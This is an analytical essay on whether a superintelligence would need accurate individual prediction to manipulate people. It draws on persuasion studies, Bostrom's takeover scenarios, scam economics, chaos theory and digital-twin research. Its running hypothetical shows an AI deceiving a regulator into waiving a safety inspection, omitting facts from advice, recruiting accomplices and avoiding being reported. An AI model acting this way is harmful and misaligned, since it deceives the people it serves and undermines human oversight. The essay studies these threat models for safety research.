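# Does a superintelligence need to predict a person accurately in order to manipulate that person reliably?

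## What the question asks

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms humans by a wide margin at almost every intellectual task. Writers on AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause harm and how to prevent it, have worried for years that such a system could get its way by talking to people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts "social manipulation" among the "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, lists its uses as escaping human control, winning support and encouraging the courses of action the AI prefers. Critics answer that people are too unpredictable for this to work reliably. The strength of this objection depends on what a manipulator has to predict, which is easier to see in a single case.

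Suppose that on a Monday an AI system has the goal of getting an official at an energy regulator to sign a waiver by Friday. The waiver would let a data centre connect to the grid before its safety inspection. The AI can exchange messages with the official, but it cannot pay the official and makes no threats. The official leans towards refusing.

The claim that the AI could "manipulate anyone at will" might mean that it could shift what officials in general think about early connections, that it could change one particular official's mind, or that it could get that official to sign a specific waiver this week. People who argue about superintelligent manipulation often switch between these meanings, and evidence for one can be weak evidence for the others.

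### Average shifts and single signatures

Most persuasion experiments measure the average effect across participants. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and skilled humans argue for policy positions in text chats with online survey participants. Each participant rated agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The effect was the mean change in percentage points, minus the mean change among people who had chatted about something neutral. By this measure, the AI was more persuasive than every group of humans, including champion debaters.

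A mean shift is weak evidence of how any one person changed. An average gain of 10 points among a hundred people could mean that all hundred moved up 10 points, that ten moved from 0 to 100 while ninety stayed where they were, or that seventy-five moved up 20 points while twenty-five moved down 20. The difference may not matter to a campaigner who needs votes, but it matters to an AI that needs the official's signature, because the official could be one of the ninety who didn't move or one of the twenty-five who moved down.

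The official's case is about *reliability*, the chance that a given person does the specific thing wanted. Here *p* is the probability that the official signs by Friday if the AI makes its attempt, and *q* is the probability that the official would have signed anyway. Reliability is *p*, and the AI's own contribution is *p* − *q*. The two can differ greatly. If the AI raises the chance of signing from 90% to 95%, the outcome is reliable but the AI has contributed little. If it raises the chance from 2% to 30%, its contribution is much larger, but the attempt still fails 70% of the time.

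Hackenburg and colleagues also report a result closer to a measure of reliability. Of the participants who began opposed to a position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI. This is still a frequency in a group, and it would be the same whether every opponent had roughly even odds of switching or half were almost certain to switch and the other half almost certain not to. In the second case, the AI's chance of persuading the official depends heavily on which half the official belongs to, and we can't tell that from the experiment. The participants had also volunteered for conversations of this kind, some of them several times, whereas a regulator's job involves saying no to people.

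Changing a person's mind is also different from getting them to act. The official may come to favour the waiver but not sign it because the legal department objects, or may sign it unconvinced to end a tiresome conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It measured whether people strengthened a view or switched sides, and separately whether they would take a concrete step such as signing a petition or giving up part of a cash bonus. In the health version, participants chose between two invented food supplements. Those who talked to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them switched preference more often than those who read a set of cards, but the researchers found no significant difference in whether participants asked to see a health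 adviser or spent bonus money on a trial of the supplement. These were small acts, and the result does not show that beliefs never affect behaviour. On policy questions, talking to the model did raise the rate of petition signing. But a measured change of view is not reliable evidence that a person will act on it.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*Persuasion*, in the broad sense that Akbulut and colleagues adopt, is any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. The kind at issue here works through communication, whether fair or unfair. *Manipulation* is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment, instead of offering reasons they could inspect and reject. If the AI sends the official accurate figures on grid capacity, it persuades without manipulating. If it invents a warning from the minister's office, or exploits the official's fear of a blackout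 it knows is very unlikely, it manipulates. A threat to publish the official's medical records would be coercion, which narrows a person's options by force and is outside the scope of this question.

Writers use these terms differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves the word "persuasion" for honest influence and contrasts it with manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls honest influence "rational persuasion" and describes manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts the main theories into those that see manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each has trouble with some familiar cases. For instance, theories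 that require hidden influence struggle with nagging and guilt trips, which are hard for the victim to miss. The argument about prediction does not depend on the exact definition, since an AI that nags the official and an AI that lies to the official both need some way to find out what works.

The distinction between persuasion and manipulation matters for interpreting the evidence, because the debate about superintelligence concerns manipulation. Most experiments measure persuasion, partly because researchers can usually record how far people's views moved but not what moved them. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because a participant may have changed sides in response to a sound argument or an appeal to guilt. They counted manipulative tactics separately. On policy questions, the model used at least one such tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed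 to, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. The two versions were about equally effective at changing people's views on policy, although the explicitly instructed model did better on some measures in finance and health.

The other reason is that researchers may not ethically do real harm to their participants, so they choose low stakes and tell people afterwards what happened. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that this makes laboratory results a poor guide to the illegitimate influence that people fear from AI. Linch's example is a covert study in which researchers in Zurich let a model post on a Reddit debating forum, posing as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. The model seems to have changed more minds than almost any human user. The study was widely condemned, and few researchers are likely to repeat it. Researchers have largely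 not measured how much better deception would work than honest argument on a wary target with something to lose, such as the official.

### Forecasts, scripts and feedback

An *individual prediction* is a forecast of what one particular person will say or do. An example is the prediction that a certain official will read a waiver request on Tuesday morning and forward it to the legal department. An estimate that seven in ten regulators would refuse the waiver is an average over many people, not an individual prediction.

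An AI could use such forecasts in two ways. Under a *scripted plan*, which engineers call open-loop control, it chooses all its actions in advance from a forecast and does not adjust them as results come in. For example, it would write five messages to the official on Monday and send one each day regardless of the replies. Under *feedback steering*, or closed-loop control, it repeatedly compares the result with its goal and adjusts its next action based on the difference. It would send one message, learn from the reply that the official's real worry is personal liability, and write the next message about that. A thermostat controls a room's temperature this way without forecasting the weather.

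A manipulator can use feedback only if it gets a second attempt, and a *one-shot* situation allows just one. For example, the official will read only one email before boarding a flight and will decide based on it. The word also has a slang sense from video games, where to one-shot an opponent is to defeat them with a single blow. EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026) quotes an October post in which Musk wrote that "super persuasive super intelligences" might "one-shot" many people, possibly including himself. The post did not define the word, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) noted that nobody has demonstrated such a capability. The video-game sense combines a single attempt with near-certain success. The two need separate treatment because success is hardest to guarantee when there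 is only one attempt.

The AI's chance of success depends partly on how many attempts it gets. If each message had an independent 10% chance of securing the signature, at least one of five would succeed about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Real attempts are not independent. The AI may learn from a failed message, which raises the odds of the next one, but the official may learn from it too, which lowers them.

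### Three positions

The debate has three main positions. The first, here called the *steerability claim*, is that a sufficiently intelligent AI could get anyone to do nearly anything by communication alone. The *forecasting objection* is that nobody, a superintelligence included, can predict an individual well enough to do that. The *feedback reply* is that a manipulator who watches each response and adjusts does not need to predict the person that well.

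Their defenders part company on several points:

- **Control and prediction.** Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that some human behaviour may be inherently unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain "precise, long-term control" of a person. In the LessWrong thread on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter holds that no agent can control things further than it can predict them. Another replies with pinball: nobody can forecast the ball's path for long, but an expert player keeps it in the parts of the table where the next shot is manageable.
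- **The length of the forecast.** AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) attacks a story in which one remark from a confined AI alters a listener's tone of voice and sets off a chain of events that ends in catastrophe. Such a plan needs a correct forecast at every link. An AI that is exchanging messages with the official needs, at most, to guess the next reply.
- **Continuing contact.** AI Impacts concedes that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, provided they adjust their inputs every day. A commenter in the LessWrong thread draws the moral for people: if influence needs constant upkeep, a retreat in nature would clear it. How much this matters depends on the goal. A signature, once given, may be all the AI needs, whereas keeping the official as a loyal ally for years is a much larger undertaking.
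- **Resistance.** The official is not a pinball. The official can become suspicious, telephone a colleague, or refuse to discuss the matter further, and a commenter in the same thread argues that an agent which corrects its own course quickly can cancel out a much cleverer agent's nudges.
- **Who has to be steerable.** "Anyone" includes the most stubborn regulator in the building. An AI that can try several officials needs only one who gives way.

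People also disagree about what would count as evidence. AI Impacts proposes looking at the most effective brainwashing that humans have managed on one another, and notes that it had not yet done so. Experiments with AI also provide evidence, but only about present systems. Linch places today's AI, across the whole range of social influence, somewhere between the median person and the median professional, well short of the top human persuaders and further still from "genuinely superhuman persuasion". Any conclusion about a superintelligence therefore has to extrapolate from weaker persuaders, human or artificial, or argue from what prediction and control require of any agent.

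## The claim that a superintelligence could steer anyone, or at least someone

The steerability claim stated so far is the strong form, which covers anyone, including the energy official. The weak form is that a superintelligent AI could find somebody who will do what it needs, even if it could not steer most individuals chosen in advance. People who warn about superintelligent persuasion often get credit or blame for the strong form, but much of what they have written supports only the weak one.

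### What its holders have said

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the social manipulation superpower as skill in modelling people's psychology, in rhetoric and in persuasion. Bostrom expects a full superintelligence to have it because an AI good enough at improving itself could acquire whatever other abilities it lacked, including empathy and political judgment. He attributes the familiar picture of a brilliant machine with no social sense to the limits of present computers and the reputation of the people who work with them.

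Bostrom says an AI has the social manipulation superpower if its skill is high compared with the skills of other agents, including the people it wants to influence. He sets a higher bar for technology research, economic productivity and self-improvement, where the AI must exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. *Superintelligence 8* applies that higher bar to all the superpowers. Bostrom's definition of social manipulation comes close to assuming success, since an AI with the superpower outclasses its targets. Whether any AI could outclass a wary regulator depends on how much influence extra intelligence gives it.

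*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's advantage over people to a human's advantage over a mouse, and Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's. An elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse but no particular control over it. Even the human comparison gives less support than it seems to the strong claim that a superintelligence could steer anyone. People can't persuade mice to do things, so they catch them with bait that appeals to mice in general, and any one mouse may ignore the trap.

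Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since around 2000, argues that people judge who is "clever" or "stupid" by comparing humans with one another, and that the whole human range may be tiny compared with the gap between any human and a superintelligence. If so, the most persuasive person in history is a poor guide to how persuasive a superintelligence could be. Yudkowsky also played the AI-box games, in which a person acting as a confined AI tries to talk a gatekeeper into releasing it.

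*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reproduces two of the best-known remarks from the AI industry. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in October 2023 that AI would probably be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He was predicting the order in which abilities will arrive. A persuader can be superhuman, in the sense of beating every human rival, and still fail with most people. In an October 2026 post, Musk predicted that "so many people" would be "one-shotted", which is also fewer than everyone. EconoTimes noted that Musk did not explicitly say that the "super intelligences" in his post were AI.

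*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a peer-reviewed paper, similarly predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes. It adds that difficulties in training make it plausible that such systems will not be reliably truthful, so their power to convince people might not depend on being right. That is a serious worry for society as a whole, but it doesn't show that an AI could convince a particular official by a particular deadline.

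### The strong claim as an argument

None of these remarks amounts to the strong claim on its own. Someone who wanted to defend it would need an argument roughly like this:

1. Humans persuade one another with limited skill and limited information about the listener.
2. Skill at persuasion can rise far above the best human level.
3. People's preferences are incoherent enough that a skilled persuader can push them around.
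4. So every person has some input, whether a message or a long series of them, that would get them to do the thing wanted.
5. A superintelligence could find that input and deliver it.

Steps 1 to 4 do not assume that anyone can predict an individual accurately. Step 5 may, depending on how the AI finds the input. The other steps have problems of their own.

Human persuaders are limited, since a salesperson learns from a few thousand conversations and knows little about the next customer. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander argues that people with good social skills probably learn them from fewer interactions than others need, and that a superintelligence could do the same. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research speeds up until it produces superintelligence. He says the team argued over whether to include superhuman persuasion and ended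 up "weakly predicting" that it was possible.

Alexander argues from the distribution of human ability that charisma could exceed the human level. If nothing on Earth could run faster than 15 miles an hour, many athletes would reach that speed and nobody would stand out. Usain Bolt is far ahead of most runners, which suggests that the human record depends on how many humans there are, and that the physical limit is higher. Charisma seems to work the same way. Most people are much less charming than Bill Clinton, so it would be an odd coincidence if he had reached the maximum possible.

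This is a good argument against a ceiling exactly at the level of the best humans. It is weaker as an argument that a persuader could be much better than they are, or that being much better would change many more minds. Nobody has a measure of charisma as clear as miles an hour, and some of what looks like a politician's singular talent may be good timing. Running is also a poor comparison because a runner's speed does not depend on anyone's consent. Suppose that 60 of every 100 regulators would refuse the waiver whatever anyone said. Then the best possible persuader gets 40 signatures, and a persuader already getting 38 can gain at most two more. In Hackenburg and colleagues' text chats, AI systems beat champion debaters, so it is possible to do better than human experts in that setting, but the result doesn't show how much better.

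Astral Codex Ten also suggests a route to broad influence. A listener who is immune to Steve Jobs may be devoted to a particular writer or online influencer, so for nearly everyone there may be someone they would have fallen for. Linch makes a related point by naming different people as the peak of different kinds of persuasion, such as Henry Kissinger for diplomacy and Bill Clinton for political conversation in person. An AI that could play all these parts would reach more people than any one human can. How many more depends on how much their audiences overlap. Ten styles that each work on 8% of people would together reach 80% if no two worked on the same person, but only 8% if all ten worked on the same suggestible people.

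To use this variety on the official, the AI has to predict which style fits, but only coarsely, as a shop assistant guesses whether a customer wants to chat. A wrong guess may show within a few sentences. Alexander warns readers not to take the argument to imply a godlike power to hypnotise everyone, and expects an ability one, two or three steps beyond that of someone like Steve Jobs.

### Exploiting incoherent preferences

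A person has incoherent preferences when their choices do not fit any single ranking. Suppose the official can refuse the waiver, defer the decision for a month, or sign with strict conditions. The official prefers deferring to refusing because it avoids a row, signing with conditions to deferring because it clears the desk, and refusing to signing with conditions because signing risks personal liability. These preferences form a circle, so whoever controls the order of the choices can control the outcome. If the AI raises deferral as an alternative to refusal, and then conditional signing as an alternative to deferral, the official ends up signing with conditions. If the official then compares signing with refusing, they go back to refusing.

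The AI needs to know three of the official's preferences to do this, and it may be able to learn them by asking. It does not need to forecast the official's week. Exploiting this kind of incoherence is therefore a way to steer someone that requires little prediction.

But it also limits where the official can end up. Suppose there is a fourth option, signing with no conditions, which the official likes less than each of the other three. No order of choices will lead there, since each step has to move the official to something they prefer. Circular preferences let a manipulator choose among the options in the circle, but not reach every option outside it. To get the unconditional signature, the AI would have to change what the official wants or believes, for example by lying about the risks.

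People may also notice that their incoherent preferences are being exploited. Economists often illustrate incoherence with a *money pump*, in which a trader charges someone with circular preferences a small fee for each swap until they have what they started with, but less money. In practice, most people would stop trading after a round or two. So people's preferences are plausibly incoherent, but this supports the claim that people can be pushed in some directions much better than the claim that any person can be pushed in any direction.

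### Finding the input that works

The earlier premises don't establish that every person has some input that works. Even if this is true, it means only that the input exists. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Perhaps one of them would get the official to sign, but the AI can't send them all.

A superintelligence could look for a message that works on the official in two ways. It could build a model of the official, try millions of messages on the model and send the one that works best. This requires predicting the official accurately, since a message that works on an inaccurate model may not work on the real person. Or it could adjust its messages based on how the real official responds, which may not require predicting the official nearly as accurately.

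The first method resembles the way researchers fool image-recognition software, making tiny changes to a picture that cause the software to mistake one object for another. They typically find these changes by calculating with the software's internal numbers or by testing it on a great many pictures. A manipulator can do neither with the official, who has no readable internal numbers and will not go through a million trial messages.

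The strong claim therefore depends most on prediction when the AI has one attempt. With months of contact, it depends more on the official's willingness to keep talking.

### The weak claim

Some of the best-known takeover stories do not depend on an AI being able to steer everyone. Bostrom retells a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI has designed a dangerous technology and needs human hands to carry out a few physical steps. The AI looks for at least one person on the internet whom it can pay, blackmail or fool, so it does not need to be able to persuade any particular person. Bostrom says that this takes only human skill, since people find gullible strangers online every day, and that one accomplice would probably be enough.

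Besides choosing its targets freely, a moderately superior persuader may be able to trade. If an AI can earn money or provide a service, it can offer people something they want in return for what it wants. An open offer isn't manipulation, because the person can inspect it and turn it down, but it can have the same result. In *AI 2027*, superintelligences need money, factories and government support. Astral Codex Ten expects them to get these partly because investors would want a share of the profits and governments would fear falling behind China. It adds that the scenario would not change much if superhuman persuasion turned out to be impossible.

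An AI's ability to influence people through trade is also limited. Much everyday influence depends on giving people things, such as a salesperson's test drive, an employer's wage and status, or a friend's company. An AI with no money or body starts with fewer of these to offer, and in the official's case it cannot pay at all.

Suppose an official's department has used the AI for six months to summarise applications, and its summaries have been accurate. When it then recommends granting a waiver, the official may agree because checking would take a day and the AI has been right so far. The AI did not have to predict how the official would react to a clever speech, because the official came to it for advice. If the AI leaves an awkward fact out of the summary, it is manipulating the official in a way that is hard to spot. Ministers already rely on human experts who have biases, and governments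 have survived this, partly because an adviser's rivals can point out what that adviser left out. That protection weakens if every department consults the same system.

The AI might also work through a few capable people whose loyalty it wins. They could do what it cannot, such as meet the official in person or speak on television. The AI can try several helpers and focus on those who get results, so again it does not need to know in advance who they will be. Linch counts this kind of relationship-building as persuasion, along with deception and the shaping of whole ideologies. If persuasion means only changing minds by talking, much of the weak claim is not about persuasion.

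### The arithmetic of choosing whom to approach

If an AI approaches *n* people and has an independent chance *p* of persuading each one, its chance of persuading at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 5% chance for each of 60 people, this is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

If a persuader has the same independent chance *p* of persuading each person, it needs to try roughly 3 divided by *p* people for a 95% chance of persuading at least one. That is 29 people when *p* is 10%, 59 when it is 5% and 299 when it is 1%. So a persuader who is ten times less likely to persuade each person can make up for it by trying about ten times as many people, without better forecasts.

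The calculation also does not depend on knowing who is susceptible. Suppose that one person in twenty would certainly agree and the other nineteen never would. If the AI approached sixty people picked at random, it would still have about a 95% chance of persuading at least one, because only the average matters when each person is approached once. We can therefore learn a good deal about the weak claim from an experiment's average, even though that average is little help in predicting how one named official would respond.

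The AI's odds are worse when it has to persuade everyone. Suppose that five officials must all approve the waiver and the AI has a 90% chance with each. Its chance of getting all five signatures is 0.9⁵, or 59%. To raise that to 95%, it would need about a 99% chance with each official. If only three of the five must approve, however, a 90% chance with each gives it a 99% chance of success. A weak persuader who needs any one of sixty people is in a better position than a very strong one who needs all of five. The AI's chance of success therefore depends on how many people can approve its request and how many can block it.

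### Letting the susceptible come forward

Approaching people at random wastes effort, and an attacker can often do better without predicting anyone. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explained how in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012). The scammers send emails that promise a share of a fortune in return for some money up front. The stories are so implausible and notorious that most people laugh at them. Herley asked why the scammers don't write something more believable.

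The answer lies in the cost of the replies. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but a scammer has to spend time on everyone who answers, and most of those people will drop out before paying. Herley treats the problem like a medical test. Let *d* be the share of people who would eventually pay, *G* the gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of corresponding with someone who won't pay. If a letter draws replies from a fraction *t* of the people who would pay and a fraction *f* of everyone else, the expected profit from writing to *N* people is

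*N* × [*d* × *t* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *f* × *C*].

Suppose a scammer writes to a million people, of whom 100 would pay £2,000 each, and each fruitless correspondence costs £20 in time. A believable letter draws replies from 80 of the 100, but also from about 50,000 of the others (5%), so the scammer takes £160,000 and spends about £1 million. An absurd letter draws replies from 40 of the 100, but also from only about 1,000 of the others (0.1%), so the scammer takes £80,000, spends about £20,000 and makes a profit despite finding half as many victims.

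The scammer finds susceptible people without predicting how any individual will behave, because they identify themselves by replying. The implausible story makes this selection more accurate by discouraging replies from people who are less likely to be fooled.

Herley's paper also describes when this strategy stops working. As people who would pay become rarer, the letter must screen out everyone else more strictly, and it loses more of its potential victims. In one of Herley's examples, a tenfold fall in the density of victims cuts the number found by a factor of a thousand. The attacker then needs experience with many victims to learn to recognise them, but can't find many without already being able to recognise them. Herley's model shows why an absurd letter would be profitable, but it does not prove that scammers reasoned this way.

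An AI can hold a conversation for much less money than a person can. If a fruitless conversation costs 20 pence, the believable letter earns about £150,000 and the absurd one about £80,000, so the AI does not need to put off sceptics to save labour. It may still want to avoid them because they can report the approach. For an AI that wants to go unnoticed, *C* mostly represents the risk of exposure.

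Recent campaigning gives a rough idea of how much filtering happens without anyone designing it. According to Tadepalli, one campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters in the 2026 American midterm elections reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. That is 170 to 340 people for every 100,000 contacted. Tadepalli treats the figures as a sign of weakness, which is reasonable for a campaign that needs a large share of the electorate. For an AI that needs three helpers, a few hundred strangers willing to talk to it for an hour would be a promising start, though some of them may have already agreed with the chatbot and others may have been toying with it.

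### Objections to the weak claim

An AI that approaches many people to find one who will help gives each of them a chance to report it. If each of the 60 people it approaches has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is also about 95%.

The AI's success then depends on whether someone agrees before someone reports it, and on whether a report stops the attempt. Suppose the AI approaches people one at a time, each has a 5% chance of agreeing, and each refusal has a 10% chance of ending the whole attempt. Over 60 people, the AI's chance of success is about 34%, compared with 95% if refusals never ended the attempt. If each refusal has only a 1% chance of ending it, the AI's chance is about 82%. The AI could contact all 60 at once, before any report takes effect, but then it could not use what it learned from the first few.

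The approaches may also fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that the regulator has just told its staff to ignore all such messages. If it has, nobody agrees; if it hasn't, each person has a 10% chance of agreeing. The average chance is still 5% per person, but the chance of at least one success among 60 drops from 95% to about 50%. Adding more people from the same organisation barely helps. An AI would do better to spread its approaches across groups that do not share rules, advisers or news.

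Attempts to influence people through volume have also had disappointing results. Tadepalli points to OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was answering. Tadepalli concludes that AI can win arguments but cannot make people listen, whereas volunteers in experiments have already agreed to listen. This is good evidence that volume alone does not build a mass audience. It is weaker evidence about recruiting one person in private, because the scale does not measure that and the recruit would have reason to hide it.

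The hardest problem is that some positions have only one holder. If the energy official is the only person who can sign the waiver, a 5% chance of persuading that official stays at 5%, however many other people the AI could persuade. The AI might get around this by approaching the colleague who drafts the official's briefings, the minister who could reassign the case, or a regulator in another country with looser rules. Each route gives it another chance, but there are far fewer than sixty of them, and some still depend on the same official. Where no such route exists, being able to steer at least someone doesn't help the AI, and its success depends on how well it can steer one particular person who did not volunteer.

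## The case that people cannot be predicted well enough

The forecasting objection is strongest against an AI that must manipulate one particular person, such as the energy official. Heninger and Johnson base their version on chaos theory. If they are right, some forecasts are impossible however intelligent the forecaster is.

### Chaos and the forecasting horizon

A system is chaotic when small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. Weather is the standard example. Heninger and Johnson point out that after about ten days, the best simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess from the local climate record. Better software cannot remove the problem, because every instrument has limited precision and small errors in the measurements grow over time.

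Suppose the initial error in a measurement is δ₀ and it grows at a rate λ, so that after a time *t* it is δ₀ × e^(λ*t*). The forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance Δ. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives the forecasting horizon:

*T* = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀).

The rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent, and 1/λ, the Lyapunov time, is how long the error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* notes that the horizon depends only weakly on the initial error, because the dependence is logarithmic. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9 Lyapunov times, to the horizon, and another thousandfold improvement adds the same amount again.

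AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* analyses an idealised game in which a ball bounces between three round disks. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so a thousandfold gain in precision extends the forecast by only 4.3 bounces. If a player can tolerate an error of 2 centimetres, locating the ball to a tenth of a millimetre gives a forecast of about three bounces, and locating it to the width of an atom, a million times more precisely, gives about twelve. Quantum mechanics rules out doing much better, so a superintelligence would face the same limit.

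AI Impacts estimates that the Lyapunov time for chaos in neurons is typically less than a second. If such chaos governed the official's decision, a brain scan 1,000 times more precise would therefore extend the forecast by less than seven seconds. But AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour at every scale, and says that some human behaviour is predictable long in advance.

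Nobody has measured λ for a person's opinions, so we can't use the formula to calculate how many hours ahead the official is predictable. Even for physical systems, *Predictability*, a paper on the same mathematics, calls the formula "too naive" to be of much use in realistic cases, partly because λ is an average and errors grow faster at some moments than at others. The statistics of a chaotic system can still be predictable, as with climate. A forecaster might know that the official refuses nineteen waivers in twenty without knowing what the official will say on Thursday.

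### How long a script survives

Prediction errors accumulate in any conversation, because each message in a script assumes that the earlier replies came out as expected. The objection therefore does not depend on the brain being chaotic.

Suppose the AI writes six messages in advance and has an 80% chance of forecasting each reply correctly, provided it forecast the earlier ones correctly. The chance that it forecasts all six correctly is 0.8⁶, or 26%. At 90% per reply, the chance is 53%. For a 95% chance of forecasting all six correctly, the AI would need about 99% accuracy on each reply.

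Better forecasting helps more here than it does in a chaotic system. With 80% accuracy at each exchange, the script is more likely than not to have failed by the fourth exchange, and with 98% accuracy, by the 35th. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the script last about ten times as long, whereas cutting the measurement error to a tenth in pinball adds less than two bounces.

The 26% is a rough figure. Some wrong forecasts are harmless, since a message about grid capacity may still make sense if the official asks about costs instead. Errors may also cluster, because an AI that has understood the official may get all six replies right, while one that hasn't may get most of them wrong. The script would then work more than 26% of the time. On the other hand, a forecast made on Monday is probably less accurate for Friday's reply than for Tuesday's, because the official may talk to colleagues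 or read the news in between. The 80% is also only an assumption, and experiments would have to test whether anyone could reach it.

### Forecasting lives

The best-known test of individual forecasting before language models was the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). In the challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when their children were fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the household had faced eviction. The teams had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also had the outcomes for half of the families to train their models on.

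The researchers scored the predictions with R², which is 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and the largest errors tended to be for families with unusual outcomes. Errors of this kind would be a problem for a manipulator, because the official's signature would itself be an unusual outcome.

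Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 families to find out why forecasts of people's life outcomes fail. They concluded in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* that we should often expect such failures, even with complex algorithms and large datasets. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) replies that the line between reducible and irreducible error moves as researchers collect better data, so a poor score on one dataset does not establish a permanent limit.

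The Challenge also required harder predictions than a manipulator needs to make. It involved forecasting outcomes six years after the last data, and those outcomes depended partly on landlords and employers. An AI writing to the official needs to anticipate only one person's reply, perhaps a few hours ahead.

### Digital twins

A *digital twin* is a language model that is given a detailed record of one real person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises early work by Park and colleagues, who built twins from long interviews with about a thousand people. Each twin's score was its accuracy divided by the accuracy with which the person reproduced their own answers two weeks later, so a score of 1 means the twin matched the person's answers as well as the person did. The twins scored 0.83 on a general social survey and 0.66 on economic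 games. But models given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored 0.74 on the survey, so most of the twins' accuracy there did not come from the interviews.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested this with 19 new studies. Their 1,784 participants had each already answered more than 500 questions, and each person's twin was given all of that person's answers. The researchers compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range, so a one-point miss on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 0.83. The correlation measures how well the twins reflected differences between people, that is, whether people whose twins gave higher answers to a question also gave higher answers themselves.

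| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A model given no information about a person was almost as accurate as a "twin", a model given hundreds of that person's answers, because most people's answers are fairly close to the average. The twins' predictions had a correlation of 0.197 with people's actual answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation between people.

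Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. Across four datasets, the models explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in the deviations. In all four, guessing the average of the other participants' answers for each person was more accurate than using the models. The models' predictions did contain some information about individuals, because when the researchers swapped predictions between participants in one dataset, the share of variation explained fell from 4.4% to almost nothing. But in that dataset, newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1, and additional training on human answers made the models worse at predicting how a given person would answer a given question.

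Models are much better at predicting groups than individuals. Ahn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between the models' average answers and people's average answers across 133 questions. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average was about as close to the human average as a survey of ten people would be. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that twins could reproduce the average effects of behavioural experiments but revealed little about which individuals differed from the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models infer personality from what people write, with GPT-4 as a partial exception.

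These results describe current models, so they are weak evidence about a superintelligence. Ahn and colleagues also estimated how much better a forecaster could do, using a dataset in which participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in participants' deviations was stable, and 39% changed. The model explained 5.3% of the variation, so most of what it missed was stable and could in principle be learned. A person's own earlier answers accounted for 58% of the stable, question-specific part, compared with about 10% for the model.

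We can convert these shares into rough success rates. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, a forecaster who explains a share *s* of the variation will correctly say whether a person is above or below average with probability 1/2 + arcsin(√*s*)/π. A share of 5.3% gives a success rate of 57%, compared with 50% for a coin toss, and a share of 61% gives 79%. So a forecaster who knew everything stable about each person would be about as accurate on these questionnaires as the 80% in the six-message example.

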